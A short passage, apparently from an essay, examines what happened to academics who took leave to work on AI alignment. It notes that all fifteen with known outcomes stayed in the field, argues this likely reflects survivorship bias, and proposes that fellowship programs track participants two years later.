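Half of them are in the first group, which is encouraging for departments worried about losing people. But the row mixes very different absences. Petersen never stopped teaching, while Weil was away for a summer and Duvenaud for sixteen months. Of those who took long leave at an AI company, two returned and one stayed, which is too few to tell whether companies keep people more often than nonprofits do.

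All fifteen people with a known outcome still work on AI, and nearly all of them on its safety. If a third of professors who tried alignment gave it up, the chance of finding no one who had quit in a random sample of fifteen would be about 1 in 440. Either very few people give up, or those who do are missing from the record. The second is much more likely, because hosts feature visitors who stayed in the field, journalists write about prizewinners, and a topologist who returns to topology after a sabbatical on alignment has no reason to announce it. Several of the fifteen, including Krueger, Petersen and Bowman, were working on AI or its risks before anyone paid for their time.

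MAISI and the MATS Residency could do better by recording what every participant is working on two years later, starting with the first intake and including those who went home and stopped working on alignment.
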